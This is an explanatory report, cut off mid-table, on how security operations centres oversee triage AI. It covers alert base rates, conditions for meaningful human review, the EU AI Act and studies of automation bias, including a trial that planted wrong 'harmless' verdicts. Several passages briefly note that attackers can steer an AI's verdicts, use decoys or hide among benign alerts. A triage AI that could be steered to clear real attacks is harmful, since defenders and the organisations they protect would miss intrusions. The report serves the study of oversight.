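# Human oversight of AI security triage when attackers target the AI's judgment

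## What security triage is, and what makes an analyst's oversight meaningful

Security triage is the first decision on an alert, which is a notice from a detection tool that some activity may be malicious. The decision is whether to close the alert as harmless or pass it on for investigation. In most large organisations this work falls to a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches the organisation's computer systems for attacks and investigates alerts. Many SOCs now use a triage AI, an AI system that gives verdicts on alerts, whether it only advises or closes them itself. The usual assurance is that a human oversees those verdicts. How much that assurance is worth depends on details of the work that are hard to see from outside, and on the fact that attackers write much of the evidence the AI reads.

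The SANS Institute (2025), a security training organisation, describes a baseline SOC as having ten full-time staff who monitor around the clock, mostly in-house. Analysts usually work in tiers. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes the common scheme, in which Tier 1 analysts do the initial triage, Tier 2 analysts investigate and escalate incidents, and Tier 3 analysts do forensics and hunt for threats.

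### The path of one alert

Every SOC runs through the same stages. Hubbard, writing for the SANS Institute, lists them as collecting data, detecting threats in it, triaging the alerts, investigating the ones that matter and responding to real threats. Suppose that at 02:40 a laptop in the accounts department starts a scripting tool, which fetches a file from an address no other machine in the company has ever contacted. Monitoring software on the laptop records this along with everything else the machine did that night. A detection rule matches the pattern, and an alert goes to the SIEM (security information and event management system), which gathers logs from across the organisation and links related ones.

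A Tier 1 analyst opens the alert and checks who uses the laptop, what the file is, and whether the IT department scheduled an update for the small hours. If an update explains everything, the analyst closes the alert as a false positive, a harmless event judged malicious. If nothing explains it, a Tier 2 analyst takes over, reconstructs what the laptop did before and after, and decides whether to cut it off from the network.

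Security cases come from people as well as automated alerts. Crowley (2026), in *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, asked practitioners what triggers a response from their team. 86% named alerts from security software on laptops and servers, 78% named automated SIEM alerts, and 77% named reports from users, such as an employee who forwards a suspicious email. Crowley notes that SOCs often hire an outside firm for the night hours, or as a first-line triage service that escalates to the internal team. Analysts were already seeing a filtered stream of alerts well before AI was added to triage.

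Mistakes are easiest to miss at triage. If a Tier 1 analyst wrongly closes the laptop alert, the result is a false negative, a malicious event judged harmless, and nothing stays in the queue to prompt a second look. A Tier 2 analyst can also misread an incident, but at least the case is open and someone is working on it.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose an organisation's systems log one million events a day, 10 of them malicious. Its detector flags 99% of malicious events (the hit rate) and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones (the false-alarm rate). On average, it raises 9.9 alerts a day for malicious events and about 1,000 for the 999,990 harmless ones. Only about 1% of these roughly 1,010 alerts point to malicious events, even though both rates would seem good in a product description.

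The cause is the base rate, the share of all cases that are real attacks. Write *b* for the base rate, *h* for the hit rate and *f* for the false-alarm rate:

share of alerts that are real = (*b* × *h*) ÷ (*b* × *h* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

With *b* at one in 100,000, the second term in the divisor is much larger than the first. Even with a perfect hit rate, only 10 of 1,010 alerts would be real, which is still 1%. Cutting the false-alarm rate tenfold, to 0.01%, leaves about 110 alerts a day, of which 9% are real. To make half the alerts real, the detector would have to flag only one harmless event in 100,000.

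Ndichu and colleagues trace this argument to the computer scientist Stefan Axelsson, who formalised it as the base-rate fallacy. Writing two decades later, they count it among the main causes of alert fatigue. They also cite one working SOC where only about 0.01% of daily alerts, or one in 10,000, were linked to true attacks, a hundredth of the rate in the example above. The figure comes from a single site and can include only the attacks that somebody recognised, but it suggests that true attacks can be rarer than the example assumes.

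A program that closed every alert without reading it would miss every attack, yet it would be right 99% of the time in the worked example and 99.99% of the time in the measured SOC. A buyer can therefore learn very little about a triage AI from its overall accuracy or from how often analysts agree with it.

### Three ways to divide the work

A SOC can give a triage AI more or less authority. Three arrangements cover most of the range.

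| Arrangement | What the AI does | What people see | When a person can correct a wrong "harmless" verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory | Gives a verdict on every case | Every case, with the verdict | Before closure |
| Filtering | Closes the cases it judges harmless | Only the cases it passes on | Not in the ordinary course of work |
| Audit | Closes cases and also acts, for example by isolating a laptop | A selection of cases, afterwards | After closure, if the case is in the selection |

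Surveys from 2026 show that most SOCs are using or testing AI, but fewer than half have made it an established part of their work. Of Crowley's 444 respondents, 79% use AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% have made them part of a defined workflow. The remaining 43% use them informally, as when an analyst asks a chatbot about a puzzling log entry. Informal use fits none of the three arrangements, so at most roughly 36% of that sample use any of them. Two vendors of AI for SOCs report similar numbers. In *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026), 40% of 250 respondents run AI in their SOC, 56% are evaluating or piloting it, and 4% have ruled it out. *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* (Kelly, 2026) reports a survey by Dropzone AI in which 39% had the technology in full production. The SANS Institute (2026) asked 536 practitioners a stricter question, and only 27% called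 their deployment mature production. Most of the others were running pilots or keeping AI in a supporting role.

It is much less clear how the settled users split between the three arrangements. A supporting role sounds like the advisory arrangement, which is probably the most common. The closest figure for the filtering arrangement also comes from the Dropzone survey, where 39% of respondents use AI for autonomous investigations. But that figure doesn't separate investigations that end in a recommendation from those that end in a closed alert, and Dropzone sells such investigations.

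There is even less evidence about the audit arrangement, and most of it suggests limited use. In Help Net Security's *Bringing AI into the SOC means watching for shadow AI* (2026), Vince Stoffer of the network-security vendor Corelight describes AI agents already doing triage, but says a human must still be in the loop before an agent blocks anything or responds to an attack. People also still resolve most threats. Woollacott (2026), in *Two-thirds of cyber threats still require manual resolution*, reports that security teams spend most of their time on reactive triage and gathering data by hand.

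### Four conditions and one measure

Users of these tools have reason to want a check on them. In the SANS Institute's 2026 poll, 63% of practitioners reported significant shortcomings in AI for threat detection and response, up from 45% a year earlier. What would a real check consist of? Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW economics institute, gives the bare minimum in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*: a person can intervene or overrule the algorithm. He adds that too many people treat oversight as a panacea. The power to overrule is necessary, but it does nothing for an alert that nobody opens. An analyst's oversight of a triage AI is meaningful when four conditions hold together:

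1. The case reaches the person.
2. The person has evidence independent of the AI's verdict.
3. The person has the time and the skill to judge it.
4. The person can overturn the verdict.

The second condition is that the analyst has evidence independent of the AI. In the laptop case, the IT department's update schedule qualifies because it does not depend on the AI's conclusion. An explanation from the AI that the download "matches routine update behaviour" only restates its verdict.

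Time is the condition for meaningful oversight that alert volume threatens most. SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), a commercially sponsored paper, calculates that 4,500 alerts a day at ten minutes each would occupy nearly 94 full-time analysts working without breaks. The baseline SOC has ten people, who also have other duties. SOCs buy triage AI partly because of alert overload, so having humans carefully re-judge every verdict would eliminate most of the time saved.

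Lack of skill is a problem that develops more slowly. Crowley warns of "confident, well-formatted output that no one has the expertise to challenge". That expertise may also become scarcer as the tools spread. Muncaster (2026), in *AI Boosts SOC Analyst Capacity but Limits Skill Development*, reports on a study by the automation vendor Swimlane in which AI reduced repetitive work for SOC teams, but some staff felt their careers might suffer. These findings are self-reported opinions and don't measure analysts' ability to judge alerts. It is still plausible that the tools erode expertise, because analysts learn to recognize attacks partly by closing thousands of false alarms.

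The fourth condition also has to hold in practice. An analyst has less power than the job description suggests if they need a manager's signature to reopen a case, or if the AI has already released the quarantined email by the time they reopen it.

The four conditions describe an opportunity to correct the AI. Whether people take it is a separate matter, and the measure for that is the catch rate, the share of the AI's wrong verdicts that the human reviewer corrects. It is the product of two quantities:

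catch rate = (share of wrong verdicts that reach a reviewer) × (share of those that the reviewer corrects)

The count includes wrong verdicts that no one saw. If it left them out, a SOC could improve its score just by showing its analysts fewer cases.

Missed attacks and false alarms need separate catch rates, as an example with invented numbers shows. Over 100 days, the SOC in the worked example gets 990 alerts on real attacks and about 100,000 on harmless events. Suppose the triage AI labels 50 of the real attacks harmless and 2,000 of the harmless events malicious, and analysts correct 20 of the missed attacks and 1,900 of the false alarms. Their catch rate is 40% for missed attacks and 95% for false alarms. The pooled rate is about 94%, even though 30 attacks went through.

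A SOC also has to count the correct verdicts that analysts overturned, because an analyst who reversed every verdict would score 100% on this measure while making the AI useless. It can't get these numbers from its ordinary records, because a wrong verdict that nobody caught looks the same there as a right one. It has to plant cases with known answers or reinvestigate closed ones.

### Three hard cases

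An analyst in the advisory arrangement might approve every verdict even when all four conditions hold: the alerts arrive, the logs are a click away, there is time, and the "reopen" button works. The approvals alone don't show whether this is oversight. With the error rates above, the AI wrongly clears a real attack about once every two days, among some 2,000 alerts. An analyst who has approved 500 "harmless" verdicts in a row may have checked each one and found nothing wrong, or may have checked none. The difference shows only on the wrong verdicts. If the catch rate there is zero, the human review adds nothing except the analyst's name on the record. The definition therefore needs both the conditions, which establish that an analyst could have caught the error, and the catch rate, which shows whether analysts do.

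The second condition fails when an analyst sees only the AI's summary, even if they read it attentively and have every right to disagree. If the AI has overlooked the strange address that the laptop contacted, the summary omits it too, and even a very good analyst has nothing to object to unless the summary contradicts itself. Some screens link the summary to the raw logs, which formally satisfies the second condition, but if opening and reading the logs takes longer than the minutes available, the third condition fails. Even raw material that is independent of the AI's verdict isn't automatically trustworthy, because the attacker may have written it, as with the text of a phishing email.

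In the last case, an analyst in the filtering arrangement never sees what the AI has closed. This analyst may be superb on the alerts that do arrive, but the first condition fails completely for missed attacks, so the catch rate on them is zero whoever the analyst is. In the invented example, such an analyst could still correct 1,900 false alarms out of 2,050 wrong verdicts, and a careless report would give a pooled catch rate of 93%. People can recover some of the loss by checking a sample of closed cases, and how much they recover depends on the sample.

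Defenders of filtering can fairly reply that the alternative was never full human review. In the Dropzone survey, 55% of alerts were never investigated or validated, and just 2% of organisations said they fully investigate every alert. Techzine's *AI does not save SOC teams from the signal-to-noise malaise* gives 63% of alerts unaddressed, from a poll of 1,450 professionals by another vendor, Vectra AI. An AI that reads every alert and is usually right could well catch more attacks than a team with a backlog nobody reads. That supports using the AI, but it doesn't make the arrangement human oversight. It also leaves out a risk, because an attacker who can steer the AI's verdict can choose which alert is dropped, whereas a backlog drops alerts regardless of what an attacker wants, at least until an attacker learns to lengthen it.

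### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as consolidated on 27 July 2026. Providers, the firms that develop such systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, monitor its operation, interpret its output correctly, disregard, override or reverse that output, and halt the system with a stop button or something similar. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, psychologists' term for following an automated judgment without seeking or weighing evidence against it.

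Article 14 meets the four conditions only partly. It covers the power to overturn very well and skill to some extent. Its list does not require that the overseer have enough time or evidence from outside the system, and only the general duty to monitor bears on whether a given case reaches a person. Legislators were more exacting about certain biometric identification systems, for which the same article forbids any action until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed the match.

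*Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the Act's focus on providers for not adequately addressing design and context as causes of the bias. SOC work supports this criticism, since an analyst with ten seconds per alert can be aware of automation bias and still have no way to resist it.

Most triage tools fall outside Article 14. They would most likely come under it through the Act's critical infrastructure category, which covers "safety components" in the running of digital infrastructure, road traffic, and water, gas, heating and electricity supply. However, ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure* states that components intended solely for cybersecurity should not qualify as safety components. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives the example of an AI that watches an energy grid's communication networks for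 intruders and alerts security staff, which it places out of scope. An AI that looks for anomalies in the grid's operating data to support decisions such as shutdown is in scope. The two may use much the same technique on the same grid, but they are classified differently because of their purpose.

This exemption depends on the word "solely", so a product that guards against both intruders and physical failures could lose it. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) points out that AI built into regulated products, such as aircraft or rail systems, can still count as high-risk by a separate route. The Commission's examples describe a tool that alerts people and runs apart from the systems controlling the physical grid. A triage AI in the audit arrangement differs considerably from that tool because it can disconnect machines that operate the grid. The examples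 come from the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a consultation draft published in May 2026.

The Act's dates have also moved. European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026, and its preamble cites late technical standards and late preparations by national authorities. The postponement covers the part of the Act that contains Article 14, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The dates now in force are 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses, including critical infrastructure, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. McCann FitzGerald reads the rules as exempting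 listed systems already in use before the 2027 date until their design changes significantly, except that systems used by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

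## Overtrust and underuse: how people respond to automated alerts

An analyst using a triage AI can err by accepting a wrong verdict or ignoring a correct one. Psychologists studied both mistakes in pilots and machine operators long before SOCs adopted AI, and most of the controlled evidence comes from outside security. Malamas and Koutras note in *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences* that few studies of trust in automation are grounded in security operations. The older research is still useful because it breaks "trust" into parts that a SOC can measure.

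### Compliance and reliance

Joachim Meyer distinguished two responses to warning systems that people commonly call trust. Compliance is acting as if there is an attack when the system says there is one, as when an analyst sends a flagged laptop to Tier 2. Reliance is acting as if there is no attack when the system is silent or gives a "harmless" verdict, as when an analyst closes a case because the AI labelled it harmless.

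According to *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009), too much compliance typically leads to errors of commission, in which a person acts on a false warning. Too much reliance typically leads to errors of omission, in which a person does nothing about a real problem because no warning came.

*On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, 2012) explains that compliance should depend on the share of "attack" verdicts that are right, and reliance on the share of "harmless" verdicts that are right. Once the AI has labelled a case an attack, its record on "harmless" verdicts is irrelevant to that case.

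Suppose 1,000 alerts arrive, 50 of them from real attacks, and the SOC can run its triage AI at a sensitive or a strict setting.

| | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks flagged, of 50 | 45 | 30 |
| Harmless alerts flagged, of 950 | 190 | 20 |
| "Attack" verdicts that are right | 45 of 235 (19%) | 30 of 50 (60%) |
| "Harmless" verdicts that are right | 760 of 765 (99.3%) | 930 of 950 (97.9%) |

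The sensitive setting can lead analysts to dismiss real attacks. Four in five of its "attack" verdicts are false alarms, so an analyst soon expects the next one to be false too. Under the strict setting, analysts may close cases they should have opened, because a "harmless" verdict turns out to be correct 47 times out of 48. Yet the strict setting wrongly labels 20 attacks "harmless", four times as many as the sensitive setting does. The difference in the accuracy of "harmless" verdicts, 97.9% against 99.3%, looks trivial because attacks are rare.

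How far an analyst should follow a verdict also depends on the stakes. Suppose opening a case always reveals the truth. Let *c* be the loss from spending time on the case, *m* the loss from missing an attack, and *p* the chance that the case is an attack. Opening the case is worthwhile when *p* × *m* is greater than *c*, which means *m* must be more than 1 ÷ *p* times *c*. For "attack" verdicts, 1 ÷ *p* is about 5 at the sensitive setting and less than 2 at the strict one. For "harmless" verdicts, it is 153 at the sensitive setting and about 48 at the strict one.

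If missing an attack is as bad as losing the time 100 investigations take, an analyst should investigate every case the AI labels "attack" at either setting. "Harmless" verdicts are worth checking at the strict setting but not at the sensitive one. Overtrust and underuse are departures from this standard, so closing "harmless" cases unread can be sensible in one SOC and overtrust in another. But the calculation treats the AI's errors as random. An attacker who can steer the verdict has much better odds than one in 153, and the AI's past record would not show this.

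Researchers measure the two responses by how readily a person raises the alarm. Wiczorek and colleagues use a cutoff from signal detection theory, the standard mathematics of telling signals from noise:

cutoff = −½ × (*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*))

Here *H* is the share of attacks the person escalates, *F* is the share of harmless cases they escalate, and *z* turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve. A lower cutoff means a person escalates more readily. Compliance is the cutoff without AI minus the cutoff after an "attack" verdict. Reliance is the cutoff after a "harmless" verdict minus the cutoff without AI.

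An analyst who, working alone, escalates 80% of attacks and 20% of harmless cases has a cutoff of zero. If an "attack" verdict moves those shares to 95% and 50%, the cutoff falls to −0.82, and compliance is the size of that drop, 0.82. A compliance score of zero would mean that the verdict did not move the cutoff. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) describes comparing people's cutoffs with the best possible ones to see whether they comply and rely too much or too little.

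### Why false alarms do wider damage

*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested whether the two responses stay separate in practice. In the experiment, 32 undergraduates used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge. They pressed a key if the gauge's value left a safe range. Each student completed 80 scored trials of 30 seconds, and the gauge showed a failure in half of them.

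One group worked unaided and another had a perfect spoken alarm. The false-alarm group had an alarm that caught all 40 failures but sounded on 32 of the 40 normal trials. The miss group had one that never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures. Both flawed alarms were right on 60% of trials. The researchers told these two groups which kind of error to expect. After each trial, the screen showed all participants whether they had answered correctly.

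| Group | Skill at telling failures from normal readings (*d′*, higher is better) | Seconds to report a failure | Seconds to report a failure after a true alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alarm | 3.03 | 0.82 | – |
| Perfect alarm | 3.20 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| False alarms | 2.04 | 1.91 | 1.69 |
| Misses | 2.61 | 0.88 | 0.37 |

Misses reduced reliance and did not affect compliance. The miss group responded to alarms as fast as the group with the perfect alarm, but they kept checking the gauge when the alarm was silent, which hurt their performance on the joystick task.

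False alarms harmed both how students responded to the alarm and how they worked while it was silent. The false-alarm group took about four times as long to act on a true alarm as the group with a perfect alarm, and they detected failures less well than students with no alarm. Their joystick work also suffered while the alarm was silent, even though their alarm never missed a failure. Their average joystick error was higher than the miss group's, 243 against 182, but the difference was not statistically significant. The case that false alarms are worse than misses therefore rests on the gauge task and on the harm to both responses.

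Dixon and colleagues suggest several reasons for the spillover. Alarms interrupt people, and the false-alarm group heard 72 of them while the miss group heard 8. False alarms are also easier to notice than misses, so they may lower people's opinion of the whole system. Perhaps participants were glancing at the gauge early to prepare for the next alarm, although their slow responses are evidence against this. The study's design could also explain the spillover, because the false-alarm group had only 8 silent trials out of 80 and so had little chance to learn that they could rely on silence.

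The miss group corrected 95% of their alarm's misses. A SOC should not expect a similar rate, because these students knew that their alarm missed failures, half of all trials contained a failure, and they could check the raw evidence at a glance.

Wiczorek and colleagues repeated the comparison with less extreme systems. Sixty students searched blurred grids of digits for a 3, which stood for a threat. Before each grid they saw a red "threat" cue or a green "no threat" cue, so both kinds of verdict were equally visible, and afterwards they learned whether they had answered correctly. The accuracy of the green cues did not significantly affect compliance with the red ones, but the accuracy of the red cues affected reliance on the green ones. When 95% of red cues were right, students relied on the green cues. When only 75% were right, they gave the green cues no weight, even though 90% of the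 green cues were right.

That result is evidence against the simplest version of the idea that people just notice false alarms more. The experiment also shows clear underuse. Students with the more accurate cues would have scored better if they had copied the cue every time instead of combining it with their own judgment.

If the finding carried over to SOCs, analysts would ignore "harmless" verdicts at both settings in the worked example, because fewer than 75% of the "attack" verdicts are correct at either setting. That is a large extrapolation, however, because half of the students' pictures contained a threat, whereas 95% of the alerts in the example are harmless. An analyst therefore has good reason to close a case whatever they think of the AI.

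Accepting more false alarms in exchange for fewer misses can also improve performance. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) had student pilots do a flight-control task while watching for aircraft on a collision course. In one experiment, the alert system produced 10 misses and 10 false alerts per 80 aircraft. In the other, a lower alert threshold produced 4 misses and 16 false alerts. Compliance fell, but the pilots judged conflicts more accurately and did better on the control task.

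The two sets of results are compatible if the harm depends on the share of alarms that are false. With the lower threshold, 72% of the pilots' alerts were still right, compared with 56% for the false-alarm group in the gauge experiment. In the worked example, only 19% of alerts are right at the sensitive setting.

*How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) notes that people may judge misses more harshly than false alarms in this setting, because a missed person on the track can die, while a false alarm may only delay the train. It also cites a fault-detection experiment in which an AI missed a real fault and highlighted an area with no fault at the same time. Together, the two errors did more harm than the sum of their separate effects. An attacker could try to produce the same pair of errors with a decoy.

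### An experiment with intrusion alerts

Layman and Roden (2023) studied the question in a task closer to SOC work in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*. They recruited 52 volunteers at the University of North Carolina Wilmington through computing email lists, the IT security office and two security courses, and analysed results from 51. Each participant played a junior analyst deciding which alerts to escalate to a senior colleague.

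Every alert reported "impossible travel", in which one user logs in from two cities too far apart to travel between in the time between the logins. Participants saw the cities, the time gap, the counts of successful and failed logins, the type of internet provider and the likelihood that the user had a VPN, which can make a login appear to come from elsewhere. They also had a playbook on how to weigh these clues. Nobody told them how reliable the detector was or whether their answers were right.

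Both groups judged 50 alerts, plus two that tested whether they were paying attention. Of the 50 alerts, 25 (50%) were false for one group and 43 (86%) were false for the other.

| | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Participants analysed | 25 | 26 |
| Real attacks escalated, median | 83% | 86% |
| Real attacks escalated, mean | 78% | 69% |
| Precision (share of escalations that were real attacks), median | 0.80 | 0.33 |
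| Total time, median | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

The groups' differences in precision and time were statistically significant, but the difference in the share of attacks found was not. The 86% group took 40% longer on the same number of alerts, and two thirds of a typical participant's escalations were mistakes.

Most of the fall in precision comes from the higher share of false alarms rather than from worse judgment. The 50% group escalated roughly 80% of the real attacks and 20% of the false alarms. At those rates, someone facing 7 attacks and 43 false alarms would make about 5.6 correct escalations and 8.6 wrong ones, a precision of 0.39. That is between the 86% group's median of 0.33 and its mean of 0.42. The two groups' average accuracy was also almost equal, at 75% and 76%.

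Layman and Roden offer psychological explanations, such as too little practice with real attacks. One participant recalled escalating doubtful cases to avoid missing a threat. Such caution may have played a part, but participants could have produced these figures without becoming worse at judging individual alerts. The senior colleague would still have received twice as many false escalations as real ones.

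The finding of no significant change in missed attacks is weak evidence that nothing changed. Each person in the 86% group saw only seven attacks, and the group's mean was nine percentage points lower, so a real decline could have gone undetected. The extra time is also hard to interpret, because false alarms may take longer to judge than real ones.

The participants were students and other volunteers who saw one type of alert and worked for less than an hour. Even 86% is low compared with the 99% that some intrusion detectors reach, and an earlier phishing experiment that the paper cites found that detection fell only when attacks were that rare. Every case in the study was an alarm, so the experiment tested compliance but not how people respond to a "harmless" verdict.

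### Automation bias, complacency and disuse

Automation bias, complacency and disuse are bad responses to automation that often get confused. Suppose the AI labels the download in the laptop alert from accounts a routine update. An analyst who sees in the IT schedule that no update was due, but closes the case anyway, shows automation bias. An analyst who never opens the schedule, because the tool is usually right and other work is waiting, shows complacency. If the AI instead labels the download an attack and the analyst closes the case unread because the last 40 such verdicts were false, that is disuse.

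Automation bias and complacency overlap, since automation bias also covers an analyst's failure to look for evidence. Competition for attention distinguishes complacency. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) found that complacency occurs when people's manual tasks compete with the automated one, and analysts face that competition in a normal SOC shift.

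Alberdi and colleagues warn against treating complacency as a character flaw. They cite other researchers who argue that the tool is often at fault, and that busy operators may knowingly rely on an unreliable tool to save effort for other work.

Jack Tilbury and Stephen Flowerday of the University of Tulsa have applied these ideas to SOCs. *The Rationality of Automation Bias in Security Operation Centers* (2024) describes analysts relying too much on automation despite contradictory information. Tilbury and Flowerday recommend choosing which tasks and processes to automate, assessing how well the tools perform, and training analysts on them. Their review of 48 articles, *Automation Bias and Complacency in Security Operation Centers* (2024), adds that analysts should know a tool's record over time and its confidence in each recommendation. In *Humans and Automation* (2024), they argue that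 clear accounts of what happened in an incident would help prevent disuse, where analysts neglect tools that work well.

The same review advises more automation for well-defined processes and for less severe, well-understood threats. This advice is sensible for ordinary errors, but an attacker has an incentive to make an intrusion look like a minor, familiar event.

Analysts may not want partial automation. Tilbury and Flowerday (2025), in *Human-Automation Preferences in Security Operations Centers*, surveyed 720 analysts and found that they favoured either fully human or fully automated handling, with little interest in anything in between, which includes the advisory arrangement. These are stated preferences, and none of this work measures how often SOC analysts accept wrong verdicts.

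### What analysts mean by a false positive

Interviews help to explain why analysts discount alerts. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven SOCs. One lead analyst said that 99% of alerts were false positives and that the team still had to look at them all. But interviewees defined "false positive" differently. Some used the term only for alarms with no real security event behind them. Many other alarms were "benign triggers", in which the detector correctly matches its rule but the activity has a legitimate explanation.

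One SOC received a flood of alerts about outdated versions of Java that its customers knew about and had chosen to keep. Another customer sold furniture, and a detection rule that worked as written raised a useless database-attack alert each time the company sold one type of table, because the product's name matched a database command.

The distinction matters to whoever has to fix the detector, but to analysts with a queue, both kinds are cases that need no action. From both, analysts learn that "attack" verdicts can wait. Benign triggers may be more dangerous because an intruder can hide among them. One interviewee described legitimate activity that shows up the same way malware would.

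The best-known failure in the paper is the 2013 breach of the American retailer Target. A new $1.6 million detection tool spotted the malware, and the company's SOC in Bangalore passed the alarm to the one in Minneapolis, which took no action. Staff had also switched off the tool's ability to delete malicious files automatically. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the Minneapolis team may have been sceptical of the alarm, which would make this a failure of compliance, but they do not establish what the team was thinking.

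Analysts were particularly wary of alarms that came without an explanation. One incident responder said he could not respect a product that did not show why it had raised an alert. Others doubted machine-learning tools because they expected more false alarms, had no historical data to train the tools on, or did not know of any organization that certified them. Only two of the 20 survey respondents used these tools.

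Some pressures have the opposite effect. Analysts at firms that monitor other companies' networks told the researchers that they passed on nearly everything suspicious because they feared fines or looking incompetent. They complied with alerts whether or not they believed them, much like the participant in the intrusion experiment who escalated doubtful cases to be safe.

Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026 for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*. Most valued large language models for repetitive work such as reports, but a majority rejected them for core decisions such as detection and incident analysis. As they handed over more work to the models, their concern shifted from false positives to attacks missed through over-reliance. They were still very willing to adopt the models, and said competitive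 pressure left them little choice.

People who distrust a tool in principle can also come to trust it if they find it easy to check. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving et al., 2026) describes a 14-month study in a university SOC, where two researchers worked as Tier 1 analysts and built an AI assistant that gathers evidence and drafts reports. Experienced analysts could use the assistant during the last four months, and in more than 90% of the cases where they did, they included its output in their closing report. Analysts used it more when it laid out its evidence as an analyst would, with screenshots of the pages it had consulted, and when they could rewrite its instructions to suit their own habits.

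That figure is encouraging evidence of adoption but provides little evidence of oversight. Use was voluntary, so analysts could leave the assistant out of cases where they doubted it. The reuse of a report also doesn't show whether anyone would have noticed a wrong one. Checking takes effort too. The University at Buffalo's *AI in cybersecurity shifts the burden from alerts to explanations* describes 32 interviews with professionals who had fewer alerts to handle but more explanations and confidence scores to interpret.

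### Both errors in one analyst

An analyst can overtrust and underuse the same AI, because they may trust its "attack" verdicts too little and its "harmless" verdicts too much. Suppose an analyst at the sensitive setting has time to open 100 of the 1,000 cases and picks them at random from the 235 "attack" verdicts. On average, they find 19 attacks and dismiss the other 135 cases unopened, including 26 attacks. They also accept all 765 "harmless" verdicts, 5 of which are wrong. If a missed attack is as bad as the work of 200 investigations, all 1,000 cases were worth opening, so the analyst underused the "attack" verdicts and overtrusted the "harmless" ones.

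At the strict setting, the same analyst could open all 50 flagged cases and find 30 attacks, then use the other 50 checks on "harmless" verdicts and find about one more. The analyst would catch 31 attacks, compared with 19 at the sensitive setting, even though the strict setting flags fewer attacks. Both settings catch the same number at about 170 checks, and beyond that the sensitive one catches more. A SOC therefore needs to know how many cases its analysts can open before it chooses a setting.

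The gauge experiment suggests that distrust may offer some protection against this double failure, but only if analysts have time to act on it. False alarms made the students less willing to rely on silence, and a distrustful analyst should likewise check more "harmless" verdicts. But the students could check with a glance, while an analyst may need ten minutes. An analyst who doubts 765 verdicts but has no time to open them will close them anyway, as a trusting colleague would.

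Alberdi and colleagues studied readers of breast X-rays who used software that marks possible cancers. They found automation bias even among users who reported mistrusting the tool. Among the mechanisms they propose is that false marks take time to explain away, which leaves less time to search the rest of the image. A reader who rejects the software's marks can therefore still miss a cancer it has not marked, in effect treating the unmarked areas as clear.

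None of these studies measured both responses in working SOC analysts, so how often the same analyst shows both is unknown. A questionnaire about trust in the tool would not settle this, because an analyst who dismisses "attack" verdicts and also leaves "harmless" ones unopened could truthfully report very little trust. If managers responded to missed attacks by telling that analyst to trust the AI less, the analyst might only dismiss more "attack" verdicts and open no more of the "harmless" ones.

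## What analysts do when the AI calls an attack harmless

Microsoft sells a triage AI for emails that employees report as suspicious. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, gave this tool to professional security analysts and planted wrong verdicts among its correct ones, with some attacks labelled harmless and some harmless emails labelled as attacks. Analysts with the AI found attacks much faster, but they were nearly three times as likely as analysts without it to miss an attack that the AI had labelled harmless.

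### How the trial worked

Bono started with 93 randomly selected emails that Microsoft employees had reported. Expert graders judged 11 malicious and 82 harmless. The AI agreed with the graders on all 93, so Bono had to create errors to study. To create a false "harmless" verdict, he took a malicious email, reversed the AI's verdict and attached an explanation the AI had written for a similar harmless email. For example, he paired a phishing email posing as Microsoft 365 with the explanation for a genuine Microsoft 365 message. He created ten false "harmless" verdicts and five false "malicious" ones, and made sure that no explanation obviously conflicted with its email.

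Each of the 167 analysts judged 25 emails. The AI's verdict was right for four attacks and 19 harmless emails. It was wrong for one attack, labelled harmless, and one harmless email, labelled malicious. Bono assigned the analysts at random to three groups:

- The Control group (52 people) saw the emails in random order and heard nothing about an AI.
- The Aware group (56) saw the five emails with "malicious" verdicts first and the 20 with "harmless" verdicts after them. They saw each verdict and could open a short explanation.
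- The Blind group (59) saw the emails in the same order as the Aware group, but without verdicts, explanations or any mention of AI.

Bono told the Aware group that "malicious" verdicts were right 80% of the time and "harmless" verdicts 95% of the time. Both figures matched the queue exactly, so the analysts did not start out overestimating the tool's accuracy. Everyone could also inspect the emails themselves, including screenshots, text, links and attachments. Every case reached a person who had independent evidence, time and the power to disagree, so the four conditions for meaningful oversight were met about as well as they ever will be.

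Pay depended on speed and accuracy. Analysts earned four points for each attack they identified and one for each harmless email they cleared. The top tenth received $85, while most of those who took part in good faith received $35.

### What the analysts gained and what they missed

| Email and AI verdict | Mistake | Aware group | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
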